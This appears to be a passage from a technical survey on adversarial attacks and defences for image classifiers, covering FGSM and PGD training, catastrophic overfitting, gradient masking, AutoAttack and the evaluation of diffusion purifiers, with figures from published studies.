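A network trained on FGSM classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but 88.7% of images that FGSM had perturbed with a budget of 8. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient, and the change it makes is so simple and predictable that the network can learn to recognise it and recover the label. The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the true label, as in Step-LL, or took several steps, presumably because iterative attacks produce more varied changes. They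 therefore advise against using FGSM with the true label to test robustness, and suggest using the model's predicted class instead.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even with perturbations that did not use the true labels. It offers another explanation, that a step along the gradient can lower the loss after single-step training. FGSM does this in the two-pixel example. Under either explanation, a model that does better on perturbed images than on clean ones has not become robust. The attack has failed, since the clean images would cause more errors.

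Label leaking is easy to miss when the model still makes many errors. Kurakin and colleagues examined an MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained with FGSM. They found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, far fewer than the errors the attack caused.

### A gradient that misleads

Tramèr and colleagues point out that a model can lower its loss on FGSM perturbations in two ways. It can become hard to fool everywhere within the budget, which is what the defender wants. Alternatively, its loss surface can bend so that the FGSM step ends somewhere harmless:

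$$L\big(f(x_{FGSM}), y\big) \ll \max_{x' \in \mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)} L(f(x'), y).$$

They call this second solution a degenerate minimum. The two-pixel example shows how training can lead there if we let the curvature vary:

$$L(a,b) = a + 0.2\,b - c\,ab .$$

The gradient at the clean image is $(1, 0.2)$ for any $c$, so FGSM always moves to $(1,1)$, where the loss is $1.2 - c$. Training on FGSM perturbations therefore favors a larger $c$. Once $c$ exceeds 0.2, the worst corner is $(1,-1)$, where the loss is $0.8 + c$, so any further increase in $c$ lowers the training loss and raises the worst-case loss by the same amount. A defender who trained on the worst corner would lower $c$ to 0.2. Both corners would then have a loss of 1, and FGSM would reach the maximum in one step. Extra steps can raise the loss by 3.6 when $c = 2$ but can't raise it at all when $c = 0.2$.

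Measurements on real networks fit this account. Step-LL reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached on the ordinary Inception-v3, but only 7% on the network from Kurakin and colleagues' experiments. The cosine similarity between single-step and multi-step perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, dropped from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradient's average size rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the gradient had not vanished, but it had become a poor guide to where the loss was high.

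If the distortion is confined to the neighbourhood of the clean image, an attacker can escape it by moving a little way off before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues' random-step attack, R+FGSM, does this:

$$x' = x + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(u), \qquad x^{adv} = x' + (\epsilon - \alpha)\cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(f(x'), y)\big),$$

where $u$ is Gaussian noise and $\alpha$ is less than $\epsilon$. It needs only one gradient, so it is still a single-step attack. In the two-pixel example with $c = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the four possible starting points lead to losses of 0, 0.5, 0.7 and 2.8, all better for the attacker than FGSM's −0.8.

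Tramèr and colleagues tested the Step-LL version of this attack with $\alpha = \epsilon/2$ and a budget of 16/256. The next table gives error rates in per cent, including errors the networks also make on clean images.

| Network | Clean | Step-LL | Random step, then Step-LL | Two-step Iter-LL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, ordinary | 22.0 | 69.6 | 80.0 | 86.3 |
| Inception-v3, trained on Step-LL | 22.0 | 26.6 | 64.8 | 58.3 |
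| Inception-ResNet-v2, ordinary | 19.6 | 50.7 | 56.3 | 69.9 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, trained on Step-LL | 19.8 | 21.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 |

On the adversarially trained Inception-v3, adding a random step before the gradient step raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%, more than adding a second gradient step did. For this network, a random direction was a better first step than the gradient at the clean image. The attack worked even though it left much of its budget unused, since with $\alpha = \epsilon/2$ any pixel whose random and gradient moves disagree returns to its original value. A full iterative attack was still stronger. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, Iter-LL with 20 steps gave the same network an error rate of 98.5%, so the random step closed a little over half of the gap between the single-step and iterative attacks.

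Ensemble adversarial training, the defence used in the PAR-AdvGAN tests, reduces this distortion. On the two defended versions of Inception-v3, ens3 and ens4, Step-LL reached 13% and 18% of the iterative attack's loss. Adding a second gradient step also helped more than adding a random step, as expected when gradients are informative. But when the attacker could use their gradients, these networks resisted Iter-LL and the random-step attack no better than the network trained on Step-LL alone.

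### Why train on PGD?

Mądry and colleagues started from the inner maximisation in adversarial training. If the attack used in training comes close to the true maximum for every image, a low training loss means no perturbation within the budget does much harm. But it is hard to know whether any practical attack comes that close.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD repeatedly on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images from random starting points, using up to 100,000 for a single image. On both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, the loss rose steadily, levelled off after a small number of steps and ended at much the same value every time. The end points were far apart, with the perturbations at nearly right angles to one another. Since many different maxima were about equally high, they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find significantly higher ones, and that a network trained to withstand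 PGD would also withstand other gradient-based attacks. They acknowledge that the experiment cannot rule out isolated higher maxima that PGD never reaches.

Their best MNIST network kept more than 89% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried, and their CIFAR-10 network kept 46%. The CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on clean images, so PGD still lowered its accuracy by about 41 percentage points. PGD training limits the damage from multi-step attacks but is a long way from preventing it.

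Further effort by attackers added little. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports that PGD with 20 steps and ten restarts came within 2 percentage points of the best attack submitted to the group's public CIFAR-10 challenge by 2020. On the MNIST challenge, PGD with 100 steps and 50 restarts also came within 2 points of the best attack.

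Extending PGD training to ImageNet took longer because it required so much computation. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) describes an attempt using 53 machines and claims it was the first. Stronger attacks later defeated the additional defence proposed in that paper, but other researchers then trained ImageNet models with some resistance to white-box multi-step attacks.

### Catastrophic overfitting

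PGD training takes a lot of computation, which gave researchers a reason to return to FGSM. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that FGSM training often works at first and then fails abruptly. The network's accuracy under PGD drops to zero within a couple of epochs, while its accuracy under FGSM stays high. They named this catastrophic overfitting.

To fix this, they started the FGSM step from a random point in the allowed box. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, plain FGSM training produced a network with 0% accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts. A random start raised this to 44.0%, and lengthening the step to 10/255, then clipping, raised it to 46.1%. With a step of 16/255, accuracy fell back to zero. For plain FGSM, stopping training just before the collapse raised robust accuracy to 38.9% but lowered clean accuracy from 85.2% to 71.1%.

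Wong and colleagues describe their method as equal to PGD training, but their results do not quite support this. When they used the same techniques to speed up seven-step PGD training, the network reached 50.7% accuracy, 4.6 points higher than with their method, although training took 69 minutes instead of 12. Their claim relies on a figure of 45.8% published by Mądry and colleagues, who used a different architecture and a weaker test.

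The details of the random start matter. Tramèr and colleagues had already trained an MNIST network on R+FGSM, and its accuracy was more than 90% under R+FGSM but 18.0% under 20-step PGD. When Wong and colleagues repeated that recipe with ten random seeds, accuracy under PGD averaged 34.6% with a standard deviation of 36 points, so some runs must have succeeded and others failed. Their own version, with a uniform start and a full-length step, averaged 86.2% and varied by less than a point.

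Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed a collapse epoch by epoch, using ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average PGD loss had never been more than 1.05 times the average FGSM loss. They also measured gradient alignment,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,u}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y),\; \nabla_x L(f(x+u), y)\big)\Big],$$

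where $u$ is a random perturbation within the budget. A value of 1 means that the gradient keeps its direction throughout the box, so that FGSM finds the exact maximum. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. FGSM training had worked while the loss was nearly linear, and once it became strongly curved, FGSM perturbations were harmless and the defender was in effect training on clean images.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced the same collapse in a shallow network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that greatly amplified small amounts of noise, and its weights had grown much larger than those of the others. Setting that filter to zero brought the gradient alignment back up from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters that caused the collapse in deep networks.

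In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) examined catastrophic overfitting at intervals of 25 to 100 batches. Over 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The images nearest to being misclassified tended to lose their robustness first. Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from a running average, which was still robust, to the collapsed network. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along this line, but 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training does not correct the drift.

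This differs from Tramèr and colleagues' account, in which training favors the degenerate solution because its loss is low. The jump in FGSM accuracy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed should also lower the training loss noticeably. Pan's training used strong label smoothing, which keeps the loss well above zero even for a perfect classifier, so any reduction would be smaller in percentage terms. The two accounts may describe different stages of the same process.

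Other recent explanations focus on what the network has learned. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model respond to a particular trigger. This comparison resembles Kurakin and colleagues' explanation of label leaking. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share.

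### Remedies

*SORA* (2026) groups the many proposed remedies into randomisation, adaptive step sizes and regularisation. Randomisation helps for a simpler reason than its inventors thought. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network on ten-step PGD perturbations pushed out to the corners of the box, and it was as robust as with ordinary PGD training (50.6% compared with 50.5%). This contradicts Wong and colleagues' belief that a network needs to train on perturbations from the whole box, rather than only the corners that plain FGSM supplies.

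The random start shortens the perturbation, because a pixel that starts high and moves higher gets clipped, while one that starts low and moves up may not reach the edge. With a step of 1.25 times the budget, the perturbation's typical L2 norm is 0.89 times that of FGSM, which corresponds to a plain FGSM step of about 7/255 instead of 8/255. Training with that shorter step and no randomness gave 45.4% accuracy under PGD, against 45.6% with the random start (both with early stopping). The linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance, which delays the collapse but does not prevent it. At a budget of 10/255, training with a random start also ended at 0%.

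Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, acts on the curvature directly by adding a penalty of one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. The table shows accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts for networks trained on CIFAR-10 without early stopping:

| Training attack | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM from a random start | 45.1% | 0.0% |
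| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| Two-step PGD | 48.4% | 9.9% |
| Two-step PGD with GradAlign | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.0% | 33.2% |

A second step during training did not prevent the collapse at the larger budget. The 9.9% figure has a standard deviation of 14 points over five runs, which suggests that only some runs collapsed. GradAlign prevented the collapse but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM, which removed much of the speed advantage over PGD.

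Results on ImageNet were less predictable. Plain FGSM training did not collapse at budgets of 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, but FGSM training with a random start collapsed at 6/255. It ended with 0.1% accuracy under PGD, compared with 20.6% for plain FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat these runs because ImageNet training takes so much compute, so the reversal may be due to chance.

The running average of the weights remained robust through the collapse, so Pan's remedy resets the weights to that average if accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. This is not enough for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too, so Pan combined it with a training loss that keeps the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images similar.

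On CIFAR-10, networks trained with Pan's method had an accuracy of 50.45% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, compared with 50.49% for PGD training with averaged weights. On CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, Pan's method was slightly ahead of PGD, 27.15% to 26.90%, with about half the computation. None of the four guarded CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, compared with half of the unguarded ones, but Pan notes that with only four runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 53%.

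A defender who starts from a robust model may not need any of these remedies. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) took transformers adversarially trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on five other data sets, using either FGSM or seven-step PGD. Plain FGSM training did not collapse at budgets of 4/255 or 8/255. For the Swin transformer, average accuracy under ten-step PGD at those budgets was 0.39 and 1.39 points lower than with PGD training, and fine-tuning took a quarter of the time. Under AutoAttack, which was tested on two of the data sets, the average gaps were half a point or less.

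When Zhao and Bagchi adjusted all the weights, FGSM training was stable only until a budget of 12, where overfitting began. At 16, the best FGSM-trained model scored 24.5% under PGD and the best PGD-trained one 34.5%. When they trained only the final layer, FGSM remained stable up to 32, presumably because the features inside the network could not change. Even so, accuracy at that budget was 5.0% with FGSM training and 10.9% with PGD training, because a longer step makes FGSM a worse approximation even without overfitting. Zhao and Bagchi contrast these results with a network trained from scratch that collapsed at a budget of 8, but that network was convolutional, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the robust starting weights.

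### The gain from extra steps

The training attack affects the single-step result much more than the multi-step result. The following figures, from Kurakin and colleagues for Inception-v3 and from Andriushchenko and Flammarion for ResNet-18, show how much accuracy each model kept:

| Model | Under a single step | Under many steps | Extra loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, ordinary, budget 16 | 29.5% | 0.7% | 28.8 points |
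| Inception-v3, trained on Step-LL, budget 16 | 73.9% | 1.5% | 72.4 points |
| ResNet-18, trained on FGSM, before collapse, budget 8 | 43.5% | 40.1% | 3.4 points |
| ResNet-18, trained on FGSM, after collapse, budget 8 | 86.7% | 0.0% | 86.7 points |

The iterative attack left both the ordinary and the defended Inception-v3 with almost no correct answers, so it was no stronger against the defended network. The gain from extra steps appears two and a half times as large there because adversarial training had made the single-step attack ineffective. An attacker could recover much of that attack's effectiveness by adding a random start, without computing an extra gradient.

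Where training has kept the gradient informative, most of the damage comes from the first step. This was true of the ResNet-18 before its collapse, and the rapid levelling-off that Mądry and colleagues observed suggests that it is largely true of PGD-trained networks. A longer search of the same kind then lowers accuracy little. On ImageNet models that Wong and colleagues had trained with FGSM and a random start, raising the number of PGD restarts from one to ten lowered accuracy from 43.46% to 43.43% at a budget of 2/255. A different kind of attack can lower it more. Pan's guarded CIFAR-10 networks kept 54.6% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD, but about four points less under AutoAttack.

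## How many steps does it take to tell whether a defence works?

Defenders attack their own models to estimate the models' worst-case accuracy. Any attack gives only an upper bound on that accuracy, because a better attack might cause more errors. Extra steps tighten the bound, and they do so quickly for models trained on PGD. With other defences, short runs have left the bound tens of percentage points too high. Sometimes no number of steps would have been enough, because the gradient was wrong at every step.

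### When one step beats many

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the paper's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The paper describes three ways a defence's design can mask gradients. An operation without a usable derivative, such as rounding, leaves the gradient missing or wrong. Randomness at test time makes the gradient vary between runs, and a very long chain of computation can make it vanish or explode.

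They also list signs of masking, one of which is that a single-step attack beats a multi-step attack. An attacker who may take many steps may also take just one, so within the same perturbation budget the best multi-step attack is at least as strong as the best single-step attack. If FGSM causes more errors than PGD, PGD is probably stuck at a local optimum. Masking is also likely if gradient-free attacks beat white-box attacks, if random sampling finds errors that PGD misses, or if a much larger perturbation budget barely raises the success rate.

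The argument concerns the best multi-step attack, though, and the one a defender runs may be weak for reasons unrelated to the defence. Suppose the loss in the two-pixel example is simply $a + 0.2b$, which has no curvature and nothing to mask. FGSM goes to $(1,1)$, where the loss is 1.2. I-FGSM with three steps of 0.25 stops at $(0.75, 0.75)$, where the loss is 0.9. Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, therefore treat a reversal first as a sign of a faulty iterative attack. They suggest plotting the loss after each step and trying a smaller step size if the loss doesn't improve fairly steadily. A reversal can even occur on an undefended model, as it did with one classifier in the GENADA experiments.

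The test can also miss gradient masking. Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception-v3 on single-step perturbations, and many steps still did far more damage to it than one. That is the expected order, even though the network's gradient at the clean image was a poor guide. If the gradient is exactly zero, neither FGSM nor I-FGSM moves the image, so the comparison again shows no reversal. Athalye and colleagues caution that their signs of masking may not cover every case. An automated check in *Auto-ART* (2026) flagged 11 of 12 configurations already known to mask gradients, but that figure doesn't measure the check's false-alarm rate.

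### Running the attack until it converges

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate against the number of steps, on at least a few inputs, and adding steps until the curve levels off. A simpler test is to double the number of steps and see whether the success rate rises. For perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, they expect white-box attacks to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but they cite a case that needed a million. They see little reason to stop early, since hardly any realistic attacker could compute 100 steps but not 1,000.

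*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a defence that combined several networks. Its developers had reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01, about 2.5 intensity levels. PGD reduced this to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250. Further steps made no difference, so the attack had converged, but repeating the 250-step attack three times for each image lowered accuracy to 7%.

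A flat curve thus means that this search has finished, but errors may remain that it cannot reach. Restarting the search finds some of them. For the rest, the evaluators switched to an attack that starts from a heavily perturbed image the model already misclassifies and moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the clean image.

### Adversarial logit pairing

A well-known case of an attack that stopped too early concerns adversarial logit pairing. Logits are the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow add a penalty to the training loss when an image and its perturbed version receive different logits:

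$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[ L(f(x), y) + \lambda\, D\big(z(x),\, z(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

Here $z(x)$ is the list of logits, $D$ measures the difference between two such lists, $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight, and $\delta$ is the perturbation found by the training attack. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, point out that this differs from the method of Mądry and colleagues in two ways. The first term is computed on clean images, and the training attack aims at a chosen wrong class instead of maximizing the loss.

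The penalty compares the clean image with only one other point, where the training attack stopped. A network can lower the penalty by keeping its logits stable across the whole perturbation budget, or by making only that point harmless. The second solution resembles the degenerate minimum of single-step training.

The defence's developers reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under a targeted white-box attack with a budget of 16/255, compared with 1.5% for the method of Mądry and colleagues. The developers' published evaluation code ran PGD for 20 steps by default. When Engstrom and colleagues raised this to 100, accuracy fell significantly. They then wrote their own version of PGD and ran it until it converged or reached 1,000 steps.

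| Test at 16/255 | PGD steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' claim, targeted attack | 20 by default in their code | 27.9% |
| Engstrom and colleagues, targeted attack | up to 1,000 | 0.6% |
| Engstrom and colleagues, untargeted attack | up to 1,000 | 0.1% |

The targeted attack made the network choose the attacker's randomly selected class for 98.6% of images. An undefended network also ended with an accuracy of roughly zero, so logit pairing had not made the network more robust, though PGD generally needed more steps to converge against the defended network. Plots of the loss around test images showed that logit pairing sometimes lowered the loss close to the image and made the surface bumpier.

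Comparing FGSM with PGD might well not have revealed this, because 20 steps of PGD can easily be more effective than FGSM's single step and still be far from convergence. Doubling the number of PGD steps would have been a better check.

The developers accepted the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the defence's published figures came from other, unreleased models. The 27.9% and 0.6% figures therefore come from different networks as well as different attacks. The drop between 20 and 100 steps, found with the developers' own code and released model, is the clearest evidence about the effect of steps alone, but Engstrom and colleagues give no figure for it.

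### AutoAttack

A defender can run PGD for many steps and still learn little if the step size or the loss is wrong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD with a fixed step size levelled off after a few steps unless the step size was extremely small, which did not give better results. They consider the number of steps a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

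Their version, Auto-PGD or APGD, adjusts the step size $\eta$ as it runs. Under the max norm, each update is

$$v = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)}\big(x_k + \eta\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla L)\big), \qquad x_{k+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)}\big(x_k + 0.75\,(v - x_k) + 0.25\,(x_k - x_{k-1})\big),$$

where $\nabla L$ is the loss gradient at $x_k$. The last term carries over part of the previous move. The step size starts at $2\epsilon$, large enough to cross the whole budget. With 100 steps, APGD checks its progress at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last check raised the loss. It also does so if the best loss has not improved since then and the step size did not change at that check. After each halving it returns to the best point so far. The attack therefore searches widely at first and then closely around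 the most promising point.

The loss matters because cross-entropy can lose its gradient when a model is very confident. Take an image for which the logits are 4, 1 and 0, with the true class first. Its probability is about 94%, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes no decision, but in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic the probabilities then round to exactly 1, 0 and 0. The gradient is zero, and extra steps cannot help. Croce and Hein propose the difference of logits ratio,

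$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. It equals −0.75 in both cases, because the scale cancels out.

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. The first is APGD with cross-entropy, and the second is APGD with a targeted form of the new loss, run against each of nine wrong classes. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help, so it needs no gradients. The gradient-based attacks take 100 steps per run, and Square Attack can query the model up to 5,000 times per image.

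Croce and Hein tested 49 models without random components from recent papers. For 48 of them, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the developers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, accuracy under AutoAttack was within 0.03 points of a result obtained with 200 steps and 180 restarts.

The table shows how much accuracy four CIFAR-10 models kept at a budget of about 8/255, in per cent:

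| Model | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, PGD training | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Wong and colleagues, FGSM with a random start | 46.1 | 45.9 | 43.2 | 43.7 | 53.3 | 43.2 |
| A defence with severe masking | 31.4 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| A defence that FAB could not attack | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

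The first two models had modestly inflated results, and the three gradient-based attacks were about equally effective against them. On the third, APGD with cross-entropy barely worked, while the targeted version caused an error on every image. Even with more steps, the cross-entropy version would probably have made the defence look strong. On the fourth, the gradient-free attack was the most effective of the four, which is one of the signs of gradient masking.

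Averages over 43 models also suggest that the loss matters more than the step size. With cross-entropy, the best fixed-step version of PGD left 54.84% accuracy, and APGD's adaptive step size lowered this by 0.8 points to 54.00%. Switching APGD to the new loss lowered it by another 5.5 points to 48.53%, with the same number of steps.

### When every step follows a poor gradient

Diffusion-based purifiers are harder to evaluate because their gradient is random and takes a lot of computation. Nie and colleagues originally reported 70.64% accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) lists this figure among results later found to be too high. They had computed the gradient with the adjoint method, which is exact in theory but in practice depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver.

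Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, isolated the effect of how the gradient is computed. They attacked DiffPure with PGD, averaging the gradient over several random purifications at every step. DiffPure kept 74.38% accuracy when they used adjoint gradients, but only 46.84% when they backpropagated directly through a shortened purification process, which removes the same total amount of noise in fewer stages. The second gradient was still approximate, but it was much closer to the exact gradient.

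A cruder approximation skips the purifier when computing the gradient, as if it returned its input unchanged. Athalye and colleagues used this successfully against simple filters. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that it works poorly on diffusion purifiers because they noticeably change even clean images. In Lee and Kim's comparison, GDMP, another diffusion purifier, kept 75.59% accuracy against this approximation and 24.06% against backpropagation through a shortened purification process.

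More steps can partly compensate for a noisy gradient, but not for one that is consistently wrong. Suppose the true gradient for some pixel is 1 and each random purification adds noise with a standard deviation of 5. A single sample has the right sign 58% of the time. Averaging 20 samples raises this to 81%, and averaging 128 raises it to 99%. Taking many small steps would also average out some of the noise. But if an approximation always gets the gradient's sign wrong for this pixel, every further step moves the pixel the wrong way or holds it at the wrong edge of the budget.

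Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found errors of both kinds in earlier evaluations. Some had averaged too few samples. Others had used slightly different time steps to compute the gradient than to purify the image, or had left out part of the path by which the input affects the result. With corrected gradients, Kassis and colleagues reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 48.05% in only 10 steps, while some earlier attacks had run for up to 100. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), which also aimed for exact gradients, had reported an accuracy of 62.11%.

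The 10-step result is close to the 46.84% that Lee and Kim obtained with an approximate gradient. Their experiments typically used 200 steps, so a better gradient may have saved many steps. However, the two groups tested different samples of images, so the figures can't be used to calculate exactly how many steps a better gradient saves.

Measured accuracy also depends on how the evaluator counts errors. Because purification is random, the same perturbed image may fool the classifier on one attempt and not on the next. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of causing a misclassification, accuracy is 90% with one purification, but only 35% of images are classified correctly on all ten attempts. Kassis and colleagues therefore also counted an image as correct only if all ten purifications gave the right class. By this standard, an existing attack left DiffPure with 22.66% accuracy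 in its original implementation and 10.16% with corrected gradients and the same number of attempts.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) introduced that attack in *DiffHammer*. They argue that averaging gradients over all purifications can mislead the search, because different purifications may require conflicting changes, so their attack concentrates on the vulnerable ones. Kassis and colleagues dispute the need for this. When the classifier took a majority vote over ten purifications, the standard attack with corrected gradients reduced GDMP's accuracy to 16.8%, while DiffHammer with the same corrections reduced it to 25.39%. On DiffPure, the two attacks' results differed by three images out of 256.

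AutoAttack's usual settings can overestimate the robustness of purifiers. Lee and Kim found that DiffPure kept 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost 17 points more than under PGD with averaged gradients. They recommend this form of PGD for testing purifiers, with direct backpropagation through the whole defence where memory allows.

### Diminishing returns and limited compute

Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, estimate that a PGD run of 20 to 100 steps takes about 40 to 200 times as much computation as classifying the image once. Much of this work is repetitive. In one layer of an undefended ResNet-18, the activations changed by 47% at the first step they measured but by only 12% three steps later. The changes were even smaller in an adversarially trained network. Their attack recomputes a layer only when its input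 has changed enough and otherwise reuses the old result. With the same amount of computation, it was stronger than PGD stopped early, especially when little computation was allowed. In adversarial training, it nearly matched PGD training with under 30% of the computation.

Most of AutoAttack's computation is also redundant for models that don't mask their gradients. In *Less Is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) removed its components one at a time on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The next table compares a robust WideResNet, a type of convolutional network, with a network that masks its gradients. The pass counts include forward and backward passes.

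| Attacks used | Success, robust model | Passes per image, robust model | Success, masked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 196 | 64.3% |
| plus targeted APGD | 32.2% | 1,440 | 75.6% |
| plus FAB | 32.2% | 3,290 | 75.6% |
| plus Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 | 86.5% |

The last two attacks used more than three quarters of the computation on the robust model and found nothing new, but Square Attack added almost 11 points on the model that masked its gradients. A defender who leaves out Square Attack to save time is assuming that the model doesn't mask gradients, which the evaluation should establish. Random starting points changed the results for the robust models by about 0.1 points or less in most cases, but added three points against the defence that combined several networks.

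Untargeted APGD can get most of the benefit of targeted APGD without attacking each class separately. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) start with cross-entropy, which gives a good initial direction, and then switch to the difference of logits ratio. Their best version also spends its first few steps moving away from an unlikely class. On a robust CIFAR-10 model, it left 67.44% accuracy after 275 seconds. Targeted APGD left 67.29% after 1,938 seconds, and cross-entropy alone left 70.28% after 272. All three used 100 steps per run, so a better choice of loss closed nearly the whole gap with almost no extra computing time.

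AutoAttack remains the standard test for adversarially trained image classifiers. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to rank them, and *VanillaBench* (2026) drew on 98 of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 models with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Researchers often shorten the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) compares several leading models, including the first-ranked one on CIFAR-10, but leaves FAB out of AutoAttack and uses a quarter of the test images. Its accuracies are about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. Defence papers also still report weaker attacks alongside AutoAttack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, includes FGSM and PGD with 20 and 100 steps.

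Testing a purifier takes much more compute, so evaluators usually use fewer images. An attack with 100 steps and 20 gradient samples per step needs 2,000 passes through the purifier for each image, and every pass may contain many denoising stages. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that a successful attack on a purifier with just nine stages took two days on two Nvidia A100 processors. *NADD* (2026) uses 512 images, Kassis and colleagues used 256, and one test in *TARO* (2026) uses 64, repeated three times. With 64 images and an accuracy near 50%, sampling alone gives a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a single such test cannot reliably separate two defences that differ by less than 10 points.

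Even recent attacks on purifiers don't always converge. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests defences for AI agents that read web-shop pages. On 20 pages, the researchers extended their main attack to 180 steps and added a restart of 100 steps. One purifier's accuracy fell by another 2.5 points and the other's by 15, though with so few pages the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 30. With the budget raised to 128/255 on ten pages, the two purifiers still had 30% and 35% accuracy. An attacker with that budget could turn the whole page grey, so stronger attacks must exist unless guessing would be as accurate.

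## Why do plainly iterated perturbations often transfer worse?

In a transfer attack, extra steps raise the target's loss only to the extent that the target responds like the surrogate. In early experiments, FGSM often transferred better than I-FGSM, although I-FGSM was much stronger on the surrogate. The usual explanation is that repeated steps overfit the perturbation to the surrogate. Part of the difference arises simply because I-FGSM, as researchers usually run it, changes the image less.

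### Early transfer experiments

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues computed perturbations on each of four undefended networks and tested them on the other three. Two were Inception-v3 networks trained from different random weights, the third was an Inception-v3 with a different activation function, and the fourth was Inception-v4. They used 1,000 images and a perturbation budget of 16 intensity levels. They mainly measured the transfer rate, which is the share of images fooling the source network that also fooled the target.

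The table gives average percentages over the twelve pairs of networks. Iter-LL is the iterated attack towards the class to which the source network assigns the lowest probability.

| Measure | FGSM | I-FGSM | Iter-LL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer rate | 54 | 39 | 12 |
| Target's error rate on all perturbed images | 51 | 46 | 31 |
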